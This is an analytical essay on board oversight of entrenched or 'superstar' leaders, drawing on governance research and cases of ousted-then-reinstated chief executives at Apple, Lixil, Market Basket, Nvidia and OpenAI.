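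Parker Conrad controlled three of the four board seats at Zenefits, a maker of personnel software. He left in 2016 with a negotiated severance payment after admitting that he had written a program that let employees get around licensing rules. Silbermann stepped down at Pinterest in 2022 after complaints of discrimination, an employee walkout and a 76% fall in the share price.

These cases show that founders with a majority of the votes can still lose their jobs, but not how often they do. Aran and Pollman chose founders who had left, and they concede that the frequency is hard to measure. As a counterexample, they cite Mark Zuckerberg, who stayed at Meta through a privacy scandal and a fall of more than 50% in its share price. They attribute his staying partly to the company's large cash reserves. In their view, entrenched control protects a founder best when the company is profitable and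 obeys the law. A founder whose only known fault is misleading the board of a thriving company would face little of this pressure.

Pressure may also come too late to save the company, as at the blood-testing company Theranos, where Elizabeth Holmes's shares carried 100 votes each. An ouster can be temporary, because a founder who loses the title but keeps enough votes can replace the board with directors more likely to reinstate them. Aran and Pollman consider it relatively rare, however, for a founder to return to the same company. Uber's investors dealt with the risk of a return by reducing Kalanick's stake and enlarging the board.

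### Power that rests on belief

Some chief executives dominate their boards without having voting control of the company. Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, call them superstars, meaning that directors, investors and markets believe they make a unique contribution to the company's value. Their definition excludes founders with majority control, whose power does not depend on that belief.

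In their argument, even strong directors who sincerely want the best for shareholders will hesitate to annoy, let alone dismiss, someone they think the company cannot replace. They may also doubt their own judgment when a celebrated leader disagrees with them. Shareholders could vote out directors who are too deferential, but they also think the leader is irreplaceable and do not want to lose them. Appointing more independent directors therefore does little good. Co-opted directors are a different problem, because their loyalty may come from how they got their seats.

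The clearest example is Netflix, whose co-founder Reed Hastings held less than 2% of the shares. Between 2013 and 2020, 25 shareholder proposals on governance won majority support, and the company consistently disregarded the results. Shareholders re-elected Hastings anyway, even when a leading adviser on shareholder votes recommended against him. They expressed some of their frustration by voting against other directors. Six of these directors failed to win majority support in at least one election but kept their seats under the company's voting rules. Netflix agreed to more standard governance only in early 2022, after its share price fell sharply.

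At the software company Oracle, most votes went against the pay of its founder, Larry Ellison, for six years in a row. He held about 25% of the shares. If he voted for his own pay, at least two-thirds of the other votes must have gone against it:

50 ÷ (100 − 25) ≈ 67%

At the same meetings, shareholders re-elected him to the board by wide margins. Hamdani and Kastiel think shareholders disliked the pay but did not want to risk losing him. They also cite a broader study in which shareholders sided with management more often when the chief executive had won prestigious business awards.

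Courts have sometimes treated this kind of influence as control. In a case over Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity, a Delaware court regarded Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder partly because of his importance to the company, although he held only 22% of the votes. The court again treated him as a controlling shareholder in a January 2024 ruling on his pay, quoting Hamdani and Kastiel's article, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

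This power has limits. In Hamdani and Kastiel's example, a board that credits its chief executive with 5% of the company's value will tolerate misconduct as long as the expected damage is below 5%. The belief that a chief executive adds this value can also disappear. John Schnatter founded the pizza chain Papa John's, appeared in its advertisements and owned almost 30% of it. He lost his job as chief executive after a public dispute with the National Football League over players' protests, and resigned as chair in July 2018 after a report that he had made offensive remarks. The shares had fallen by about 30% over nine months, but closed 11% higher on the day he resigned. The board then adopted a defence that stopped him from raising his stake to 31%.

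### Is the leader really irreplaceable?

Hamdani and Kastiel's argument does not depend on whether the belief is correct, but the answer matters a great deal to a board that has to decide whether to give way.

A fall in the share price when a leader leaves, such as Nvidia's between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement in November 2026, reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Sudden deaths and illnesses are better evidence of a leader's value because they are less likely than a dismissal to result from the company's own troubles. Studies that Hamdani and Kastiel review found larger losses when the chief executive was young and new to the post, or when the business depended heavily on skilled people. Shareholders made large gains on average when older, long-serving and entrenched chief executives departed suddenly.

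To separate a leader's actual value from investors' belief in it, researchers could compare the fall in the share price after the leader leaves with the company's profits over the next few years, relative to similar companies whose leader stayed. If profits held up, investors had overrated the leader. A drop in profits would be harder to interpret, because the fall in the share price could have caused it. A company whose shares have collapsed may struggle to raise money or keep employees whom it pays in shares, even if the old leader had contributed nothing.

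Staff behavior is easier to observe. Kim and Kim (2026) used US Census records that link employers with employees in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, and focused on founders who died prematurely. More employees left after a founder's departure, especially those who had worked with the founder for longer. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups. In related research on 33,000 start-ups, described by Rice Business, companies that unexpectedly lost a founder were less able to change course, measured by moves to a new location or industry.

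By contrast, Hamdani and Kastiel cite evidence that the "founder premium", the better performance or higher value of companies run by their founders, disappears as a company matures. A founder's influence over the staff may therefore keep growing after the founder's advantage as a manager has gone. The studies cover different kinds of company, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, a staff revolt shows that dismissing the founder would harm the company, but it doesn't show that the founder is the best person for the job.

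The effects of a founder's death are also an imperfect guide to the effects of a dismissal. A dismissed founder can start a rival company and recruit former colleagues, which would make a dismissal more damaging to the company than a death. But a board that plans a dismissal can have a successor ready.

### What happens when companies replace founders

Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied 11,929 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% replaced at least one founder. Those companies were less likely to go public or find a buyer, but this may be because investors replace founders mainly when a company is already in trouble.

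To deal with this, the researchers used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining rival companies. Where courts enforce these agreements more strictly, start-ups find it harder to hire experienced outsiders and replace fewer founders. Because a change in state law is unrelated to how any particular start-up is doing, it can help show the effect of replacement itself. In this analysis the result reversed, and replacing a founder made a stock-market listing or an attractive acquisition more likely. The effect was stronger for founders in top executive posts.

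The method is valid only if the laws affect a start-up's success solely through the replacement of founders. Strict enforcement could also make it harder to hire other employees, in which case the method would overstate the benefit of replacement. The finding also applies mainly to companies that replace a founder because a suitable outsider is available, and it provides little evidence about boards that remove a founder without having a successor.

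Nearly 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role, but Ewens and Marx found that replacement helped more when the founder left. This fits Quigley and Hambrick's finding that a former chief executive who stays on as chair limits the successor's freedom to change direction. Boards may therefore have a reason to prefer that a replaced founder leave the company, although the founder may take staff along.

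Other studies are less favourable to replacement. Chen and Thompson (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, examined 4,172 Danish start-ups. Those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew much faster. Chen and Thompson suggest that both the worst and the best companies tend to replace founders, so an average would be misleading. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, found that young British companies did worse after senior managers left. Wang studied managers whose opportunities elsewhere had improved because of a local business policy, so many of these companies probably lost people they wanted to keep, rather than replacing people their boards considered unsuitable.

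The start-up evidence suggests that founders are often replaceable if someone capable is available. It is less reassuring for a company the size of OpenAI or Nvidia, where far more people may have made plans that depend on one leader.

### Dual-class companies as they age

A founder may become less skilled at running the company but still hold the extra votes that dual-class shares provide. Axios reported that governance scholars at Harvard Law School made this point about Musk, who would be 84 in 30 years. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they can keep control while bearing less of the cost of their mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel argued in 2017 that, for these reasons, dual-class shares become more costly and less beneficial as a company ages.

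Hamdani and Kastiel cite later empirical studies that they say confirm the argument, but Aran and Pollman see no conclusive link between dual-class shares and poor economic outcomes. The question is hard to settle because founders can insist on extra votes mainly when investors are keen to buy. Their companies may do well at first for that reason alone, and a later decline may be a return to normal rather than an effect of entrenchment.

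Many companies now limit how long the extra votes last. Among dual-class companies going public, the share with a time limit, known as a sunset clause, rose from 26% in 2017 to 47% in 2020. The Council of Institutional Investors wants the extra votes to end within seven years unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them. SpaceX's proposed terms had no time limit.

### What a failed removal changes

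When a founder has complete formal control, a failed removal should change little. The directors and investors already knew that the founder could replace the board. A successful ouster is more informative at such a company, because it shows that the founder's votes gave less protection than everyone had assumed.

When a leader's power is mainly informal, by contrast, nobody knows beforehand how many employees would resign or how far the shares would fall after a dismissal. To apply Hamdani and Kastiel's rule with invented figures, suppose directors credit the leader with 5% of the company's value and discover misconduct that they expect to cost 8%. They dismiss the leader, but after staff threaten to leave and investors protest, they raise their estimate from 5% to 20% and reverse the decision. From then on, they will tolerate the same misconduct. Oversight is weaker, even though the leader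 has no new rights and may be no more valuable than before. Employees have also learned how many of their colleagues would follow the leader, which makes the next threat to resign more credible.

As happened at Netflix and Papa John's, this effect can fade, unless the leader has meanwhile turned informal power into formal rights. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that founders do this when their companies go public, by demanding extra votes while investors think them indispensable. Those votes become most valuable to founders once investors have changed their minds. Boards sometimes grant such requests later too, as when WeWork's directors approved a share restructuring that gave Neumann more control.

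A leader whom the board has just reinstated can bargain from a similarly strong position. If the leader wins extra votes or a veto over new directors then, those powers would remain even after belief in the leader had faded.

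## Companies that took back a leader they had forced out

Whether a leader turns a victory over the board into lasting power depends on the terms of the return. Apple, the Japanese building-products group Lixil, the New England supermarket chain Market Basket and Nvidia each forced out a leader and later took him back. The useful questions about each company are who forced the exit and the return, which directors left, what new checks were added, and whether anyone restrained the leader afterwards.

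These famous cases are not a random sample. People remember Steve Jobs's return because Apple went on to become one of the world's most valuable companies. The list would not include a founder whose second term ended in an obscure bankruptcy, or a leader whose board quietly dropped a planned dismissal. The cases can show how a returning leader gains or loses protection, but not how often this happens.

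### Apple and Lixil

In May 1985 Apple's directors sided with the chief executive, John Sculley, in a power struggle with Steve Jobs, and removed Jobs as head of the Macintosh division. Jobs resigned as chairman that September. By late 1996 Apple was in serious trouble and needed a new operating system, so it agreed to buy NeXT, the computer company Jobs had founded after leaving, and he came back as an adviser. In July 1997 the board forced out the chief executive, Gil Amelio, and had nobody else of Jobs's standing to turn to.

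Jobs used this bargaining power to insist that most of the directors resign, and only Edgar Woolard and Gareth Chang stayed. The new members included Jobs and his close friend Larry Ellison of Oracle. Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts almost exactly this outcome for a leader whom the directors cannot replace. Jobs became interim chief executive in September 1997 and dropped "interim" from his title in 2000.

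Apple's new board faced a test in 2006, when the company investigated the backdating of share options, which lets staff buy shares at an earlier, lower price. A committee of two directors found that Jobs had known about or recommended some favourable dates, but cleared him of misconduct. US regulators later charged two former executives but not Jobs. The committee may well have been right, but both its members had joined the board with Jobs or after him, so outsiders could not tell whether it had been fair or deferential.

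Kinya Seto of Lixil was a hired chief executive, not a founder. In October 2018 the company announced that its chairman, Yoichiro Ushioda, whose father had founded one of the businesses that merged to form Lixil, would replace him. Seto said Ushioda had told him that the nominating committee wanted him to leave, while the committee had heard that Seto wished to leave. Institutional investors called for a shareholder meeting to remove Ushioda, who announced in April 2019 that he would step down.

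Seto then proposed his own list of eight directors, including himself. In June 2019 shareholders elected all eight, along with six of the company's candidates, and the new board made him chief executive the same day.

Both men returned with a board they had helped to choose, but only Seto owed his return to a shareholder vote. Lixil's directors face election every year, and its investors had just shown that they would act against a chairman with strong family ties to the company. The failed removal therefore probably increased the shareholders' power, even though Seto had picked most of the board. He was still chief executive five years later, which could mean that investors were satisfied with him or that he had become hard to remove.

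### Market Basket's revolt

Market Basket is the only one of the four companies to have dismissed its leader again after his return. Two branches of the Demoulas family had fought over the company for decades. In the 1990s a Massachusetts court found that one branch had cheated the other out of shares and awarded the wronged branch 50.5% of the company. The state's highest court upheld the ruling in 1997.

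Arthur T. Demoulas belonged to the family branch that owned 49.5% of the company, but he became chief executive in 2008 because one shareholder from the majority branch sided with him. When she changed sides in 2013, his cousin and rival, Arthur S. Demoulas, gained control of the board.

Arthur S.'s side accused Arthur T. of spending without approval and ignoring the directors. In July 2013 the board met to consider dismissing him, but employees rallied in his support and the directors put off a decision. In June 2014 they dismissed him and brought in two outsiders as co-chief executives. Directors backed by a majority owner have less to fear from a failed attempt to dismiss a leader, since the leader cannot easily remove them from the board.

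The second protest was far larger. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, customers shopped elsewhere, and shelves emptied across the chain's 71 stores. The staff were loyal to Arthur T. because the company paid generous bonuses, shared its profits with them, and, under his leadership, covered heavy losses in their retirement plan after the 2008 financial crisis.

The employees had no votes, but they could destroy much of the value of the majority's shares. In late August 2014, after the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire had joined the negotiations, Arthur S.'s side agreed to sell its 50.5% to Arthur T.'s side for more than $1.5 billion. Arthur T. went back to work at once. Nobody had to persuade the directors who had dismissed him, because the shareholders who backed them were selling.

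### How Market Basket could dismiss him again

Research on failed coups and takeovers suggests that leaders are safest when they can get rid of their challengers. Arthur T. had done so at great expense, but he had not acquired a majority. His position still depended on his family's goodwill, because after the purchase he owned about 28% of the company and his three sisters together owned about 60%. If the sisters' stakes were equal, the support of one sister would have given him only about 48% of the votes.

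By 2025 Arthur T. Demoulas, Market Basket's chief executive, had lost the support of his sisters, who backed the three directors on the board's executive committee. The directors said that he kept budgets and plans from them, resisted their oversight and wanted his children to succeed him. His side rejected the accusations and called the board's actions a hostile takeover. In May 2025 the directors put him on leave along with two of his children and several executives, alleging that he had begun to plan a work stoppage. They hired a law firm to investigate. Mediation failed, and they dismissed him in September.

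These directors had clearly learned from 2014. They suspended him more than three months before dismissing him, which let them see how staff would react while they could still reverse the suspension. They also suspended some of the managers best placed to organise a protest, left familiar people in charge of the stores, and promised to keep the bonuses, profit sharing and low prices. Some employees and customers protested, but the stores stayed open and stocked.

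The directors also asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to confirm the dismissal. In such a case, the court decides whether directors acted within their powers. Even if it ruled against them, the sisters could elect a board that could dismiss him again, so his future depends more on the owners' support than on the court's ruling.

His reinstatement in 2014 may have weakened oversight for a decade without making him impossible to remove. The complaints about him in 2025 are much like those of 2013, which suggests that he had always treated boards this way. But if the directors' account is right, he continued to do so for years after his return, while the owners either did not know or did not mind.

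### Nvidia's eleven days without Huang

Nvidia's directors reversed themselves much faster. On 8 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its board was starting an independent investigation because of reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. Two days later the independent directors said they had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

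OpenAI's board removed co-founder Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was reinstated within days, after most employees threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. In March 2024, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board alongside three new directors. Because his return coincided with this turnover, it is hard to separate the effect of reinstatement on oversight from the effect of replacing the directors.

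Nvidia's directors met on 11 November to consider removing Jensen Huang as CEO, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust Jensen Huang after second affair report* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story that they were preparing to remove him. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thought the second report made it "much tougher for the board to leave him in position", but also said, "Jensen is Nvidia, right?" Bernstein cut its target price for the shares from $400 to $200.

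On 12 November Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and began searching for a permanent one. It also appointed Jones as its first chair. He had sat on the board since 1993, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黄仁勋“复仇”？* (2026).

*Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Bond and Ruwitch, 2026) reported on 17 November that Huang had soon made it known he would be "honored" to return. Jones ruled it out on that day's earnings call. The directors had accepted Huang's resignation unanimously, and six days later all ten voted to take him back, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). No director had publicly taken Huang's side against the others.

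### How much investors thought Huang was worth

Ehsan (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Board Reportedly Isn’t Considering Bringing Jensen Huang Back* that Nvidia had lost about $2 trillion in market value between a peak in October and 17 November. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* that the loss was over $2.5 trillion by the time the board reinstated Huang. Some of the fall may have been unrelated to him.

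The rebound on 23 November is easier to interpret. The shares were up about 34% at midday, according to Nolan. If his return caused the whole rise, investors believed that he accounted for

1 − 1/1.34 ≈ 25%

of the company's value with him in charge. Under Hamdani and Kastiel's rule, directors who shared that belief would tolerate any misconduct that they expected to cost less than a quarter of the company's value. At Nvidia's size, that would cover almost anything short of a catastrophe.

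The estimate could be too low, because some investors already expected his return. If investors had put the chance at one in three, the same rise would imply he was worth about 38% of the company. The estimate could also be too high, because part of the rise reflected relief that the uncertainty was over, and perhaps hopes of better treatment from a White House that had wanted him back.

Other companies' shareholders also gained. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 5% that day. Before Huang's resignation Nvidia had made up about 6% or 7% of the index, so its own shares contributed only about

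0.34 × 6.5 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

and other companies supplied the rest. Their owners had no vote at Nvidia, but many of them had money riding on the AI boom and a strong interest in seeing the board give way.

### Who pressed for Huang's return

Elon Musk and many technology founders publicly lobbied for Huang. Paul Graham, who founded the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake, except the board members, who he said were not in tech.

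Trump said that he had spoken to Nvidia's directors "directly and indirectly", and unnamed sources told Semafor that he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026). Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its advanced chips in China, and it had been lobbying for looser limits. A director could therefore have concluded that defying the president would hurt the company, whatever Huang's merits as a manager.

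The Business Times also cites the law professor Jeffrey Gordon, who calls this style of intervention "Presidentialism". According to the newspaper, it is clearest where chief executives form close bonds with Trump and so insulate themselves from their boards. Unlike the loyalty of staff or investors, this source of power depends on one politician and could disappear when he loses interest or leaves office.

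Nvidia's staff seem to have played a smaller part in Huang's return than employees did in the reinstatements at Market Basket, or at OpenAI in 2023. Huang thanked them for their support. But according to a Bloomberg report that Bomey cites, the board did not consult the company's senior leaders, who learned of his return at the last minute.

The directors said they were satisfied about Huang's candour and about national security, but they reinstated him before the investigation they had ordered was finished, so they could not have relied on its conclusions. Their confidence about national security rested on advice from a government whose president was campaigning for Huang. Still, the government has intelligence that no board could gather, and it would have been odd to ignore it. An outsider can't tell how much of the government's "input" was information and how much was pressure.

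### New checks at Nvidia

Nvidia stressed that the investigation would "proceed to conclusion" and that Huang would cooperate with it. The investigation's findings will go to directors who have already declared their confidence in him. If those findings are damaging, the directors must reverse themselves again or explain why the findings do not matter.

Nvidia created the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on 17 November, while Huang was still out of the company. Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chair of Goldman Sachs, leads the committee, and its other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. It must meet at least four times a year, partly without management present, and can hire its own experts. Nvidia initially said its national-security and trade-compliance teams would report directly to the committee, and to Kress on day-to-day matters.

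That gives directors a source of information that does not run only through the chief executive, which improves oversight. The committee's chair had little history with Huang. She joined the board in July 2026, after Nvidia named her in May and Huang praised her.

The plans for a chief compliance officer are less reassuring. On 23 November, the day Huang returned, Nvidia said the officer would report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. A week later, it said the officer would report to "the CEO and Board of Directors". Bonifacic (2026) reported the change in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, a headline that omits the board. The chief security officer and a new vice president leading a national-security team will also report to Huang.

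How much this matters is open to dispute. *暫無大幅改組董事會計劃* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, reports that John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters the new post was almost certainly more symbolic than substantive. Adrian Balfour, founder of the consultancy Envorso, said that reporting to both is common, and that the important question is who hires and fires the compliance officer and sets their pay. If Huang decides those things, an officer who wants to tell the board something unwelcome about him has the same problem as a director who depends on him for renomination.

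Still, the change is the closest thing so far to direct evidence that oversight weakened after Huang's return. The post was going to report to directors, but within a week it was changed to report partly to him. This is only one post, and nobody has filled it yet.

### Is the board now toothless?

Governance experts told Bomey that the reinstatement left the board "nearly toothless" in holding Huang to account. Charles Elson, formerly of the University of Delaware, said that Huang had hidden the relationship from the directors and asked whether they could ever rely on his statements again. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, asked what constraints the board could still put on him "if he can get away with this". Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale called for all the directors to resign.

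Peter Cohan of Babson College made the causal claim most plainly, telling the Associated Press that Huang "has seen that he can do anything he wants". A leader would be expected to learn this when a board tries to dismiss him and fails. But Huang also learned that the same directors were prepared to let him go, and he lost the job for eleven days and suffered a great deal of public embarrassment. A leader might draw either lesson from such an experience, or both.

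Nvidia did not immediately respond to Bomey's request for comment. In the board's announcement, Jones called Huang "the right person to lead NVIDIA" and said his return was in the interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers. That explains why the directors wanted him back, but they answered the charge that they could no longer restrain him only by pointing to the investigation and the new committee.

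Elson also thought the decision undermined Kress, who had reportedly clashed with Huang over some of his most aggressive financing plans. She remains finance chief. If she left, a second dismissal would be harder, because the board would lose an executive who had been willing to disagree with Huang and had just shown that she could stand in for him.

The experts' argument is strongest for conduct like that of November 2026. If something much worse emerged, such as proof that Huang had knowingly broken export rules, he might quickly lose the president's support and the investors' enthusiasm, in which case the board would not need much courage to act.

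### Conflicting reports about Nvidia's directors

On 30 November Semafor reported that the board was considering adding members or replacing some current ones to calm criticism that it had not supervised the company and Huang effectively. One of its sources said that no formal process had begun and that things could change. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *英伟达突传重磅！美媒爆料：董事会酝酿重大改组 黄仁勋罢免风波余震未消* (2026) repeats these details and Semafor's observation that the board has few technology executives or experienced chief executives.

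Later that day Reuters quoted a person familiar with the board's thinking as saying there were no plans for sweeping changes, though the directors were always looking for ways to improve how the board worked and who sat on it. CNBC reported much the same, according to Sing Tao Daily. The accounts contradict each other less than the headlines do, since a board could be discussing one or two new seats without planning an overhaul.

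凤凰网 asks in its headline whether Huang is taking revenge, but Semafor's account, as 凤凰网 relays it, does not show that he was behind the idea. The site also treats a recovery in Nvidia's shares that morning as a sign that investors welcomed the idea. The shares had been down more than 2.5% and closed up almost 1.4%. But they kept their gains after the denial, so the news about the board may have had little to do with the rise.

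The choice of any new directors will matter more than their number. Critics want people who know the technology industry, which is reasonable for a company like Nvidia. But many of the industry's best-known founders had just campaigned for Huang's return. A board with more of these founders could understand the business better but be less willing to dismiss him.

### Comparing the four companies

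| | Who forced the exit | Who or what forced the return | Directors who left | Checks after the return | Later restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | The board, siding with Sculley | The company's decline and the lack of a better candidate | All but two | A mostly new board, chosen with Jobs's agreement | Directors investigated share options and cleared Jobs |
| Lixil | The chairman | Shareholders | Ushioda and others | Yearly elections, with investors who had already intervened | Still in post five years later |
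| Market Basket | The majority owners' board | Staff and customers, then a purchase of shares | Those who represented the sellers | The sisters' majority stake | Dismissed again after 11 years |
| Nvidia | The board, after press reports | Investors, technology founders and the president | None by early December 2026 | A national-security committee and a planned compliance chief | Investigation still open |

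Replacing directors did not consistently weaken restraint on the returning leader in these cases. Jobs and Arthur T. Demoulas both returned to boards without most of their old opponents, but only Jobs remained secure. Demoulas was vulnerable because other people held a majority of the votes at Market Basket and eventually wanted to use it against him. Jobs had no majority either, but Apple's results gave its shareholders no reason to oppose him.

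Nvidia's directors have more formal power than they may feel they have. Huang owns only a few per cent of the shares, and nobody has announced any new voting rights for him. His protection comes from Trump's support and the belief that Nvidia needs him, and he could lose both without any change in the company's rules. Superstar chief executives at other companies have lost their protection in this way, usually after a long fall in the share price.

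### What a few weeks can show

By 5 December 2026, Huang had been back for 12 days. In Lyman's data, the ordinary risk of a forced exit is about 3% a year, or about 0.1% in any 12-day period. The fact that the board has not dismissed him again is therefore no evidence that it has become weaker.

Even a long wait would help surprisingly little. Suppose the reinstatement either left his risk of dismissal at 3% a year or halved it to 1.5%, and that both seem equally likely today. The chance of ten years without a dismissal is

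0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% if nothing changed, and 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86% if the risk halved

After ten quiet years, an observer should put the probability that the risk had halved at only 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.74), or about 54%. Market Basket had more than ten quiet years before a dismissal.

The first weeks are also unusual because of the outside scrutiny. The FBI, the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and California's attorney general have been looking into Huang or Nvidia. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang apologised for falling short of company standards, PBS News reported. This scrutiny gives directors good reason to look vigilant. A committee that meets often while senators are asking questions may do much less in 2028, or it may prove to be the most useful result of the crisis.

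Other evidence will be available sooner than a second dismissal. Nvidia will have to decide how much of the investigation to publish. It will appoint a compliance chief and may disclose who can dismiss that person. At the next annual meeting, shareholders can vote against directors they blame for the resignation or for the reversal. Shareholders angry about the resignation want the opposite of what those angry about the reversal want, so a large vote against Jones would be hard to interpret unless the investors explained their votes.

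## OpenAI before and after the failed removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's reversal came three years before Nvidia's, so there is far more evidence about what followed. OpenAI's directors, legal structure and safety rules have all changed since Sam Altman returned. Some changes came with his return, and others came later for other reasons.

### The board's power in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a commercial arm, which the nonprofit controlled, to raise money from investors, and it capped their profits. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits humanity, and no duty to maximise investors' returns. They elected new directors themselves and, unlike directors of an ordinary Delaware company, could remove one another. Microsoft had committed about $13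 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Three of the nine directors left during 2023, and the others could not agree on replacements. The remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority required four votes, so if Altman and Brockman opposed a dismissal, every other director had to support it.

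On 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman as chief executive, took him off the board, removed Brockman as chair and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

Murati soon sided with Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in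 the dismissal.

Employees often don't carry out threats like this, because they would give up pay and shares and might find that few colleagues follow. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Many employees also stood to gain from Altman's return. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while he was gone. The letter did not commit anyone to leave, so the signatures may overstate how many people would have gone to Microsoft. But the directors could have found out only by refusing the employees' demands, and if they had guessed wrong, they could not have rebuilt the company.

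Microsoft did not depend on the board to protect its investment. It supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to much of its technology, so it could have hired OpenAI's staff and continued the work. The directors would then have kept full legal control of a company with few staff, while the research moved to a business that no nonprofit controlled. Even a director who thought the dismissal was right could conclude that reversing it served the mission better.

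At least one director seems to have reasoned differently. In their letter, employees accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return.

### What Sutskever said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. The lawsuit produced sworn accounts of the dismissal. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati.

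Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Directors with doubts in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model wait in the same way. Sutskever judged the board correctly but misjudged the employees, whom he had not expected to feel strongly either way.

He also testified that over the following weekend the directors discussed a merger with the rival AI company Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined business. He opposed the idea, and the merger did not happen. The board was considering it a day after dismissing its chief executive, so it had evidently not settled on a lasting successor.

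The participants still disagree about why the directors acted. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety did not prompt the dismissal. Toner and Taylor could both be right, because directors can distrust what a chief executive tells them about safety without believing that a particular product is dangerous.

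Accounts of the staff revolt conflict too. In their letter, employees presented it as a judgment on the directors' competence. Toner said employees heard that either Altman would return immediately or the company would be destroyed, and that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. The signatures do not show how many people signed for each reason.

### Who chose the new directors

Both sides made concessions. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. The two new directors were Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Messages disclosed in the Musk lawsuit show that Altman discussed candidates with Microsoft executives during the negotiations, so he had some influence over the choice but did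 not choose the board alone.

In March 2024 the new board reappointed Altman as a director and added three outsiders, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Later that year it added Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It added the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi in January 2025. Simo left the board to become an OpenAI executive. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the publication of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

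In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers to its board, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) took their appointment as a sign that the company was preparing to go public. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, was joining its board.

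The table applies Coles and colleagues' measure of co-option to these changes. Altman became chief executive in 2019.

| Nonprofit board | Directors | Joined after Altman became chief executive | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal, November 2023 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| After his return, November 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |

Most of the increase came as soon as Altman returned, which is consistent with the failed removal having weakened oversight. But the measure counts Taylor and Summers as Altman's directors, even though his opponents had agreed to their appointment.

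The board also became more independent by the usual standard, since OpenAI's own executives held three of its six seats in 2023 and one of 11 in 2026. Yet Sutskever, one of the three executives on the 2023 board, had started the removal, using information from another executive. Outside directors seldom see a chief executive's daily work, so a board with more of them may be freer to act but know less about how the chief executive behaves.

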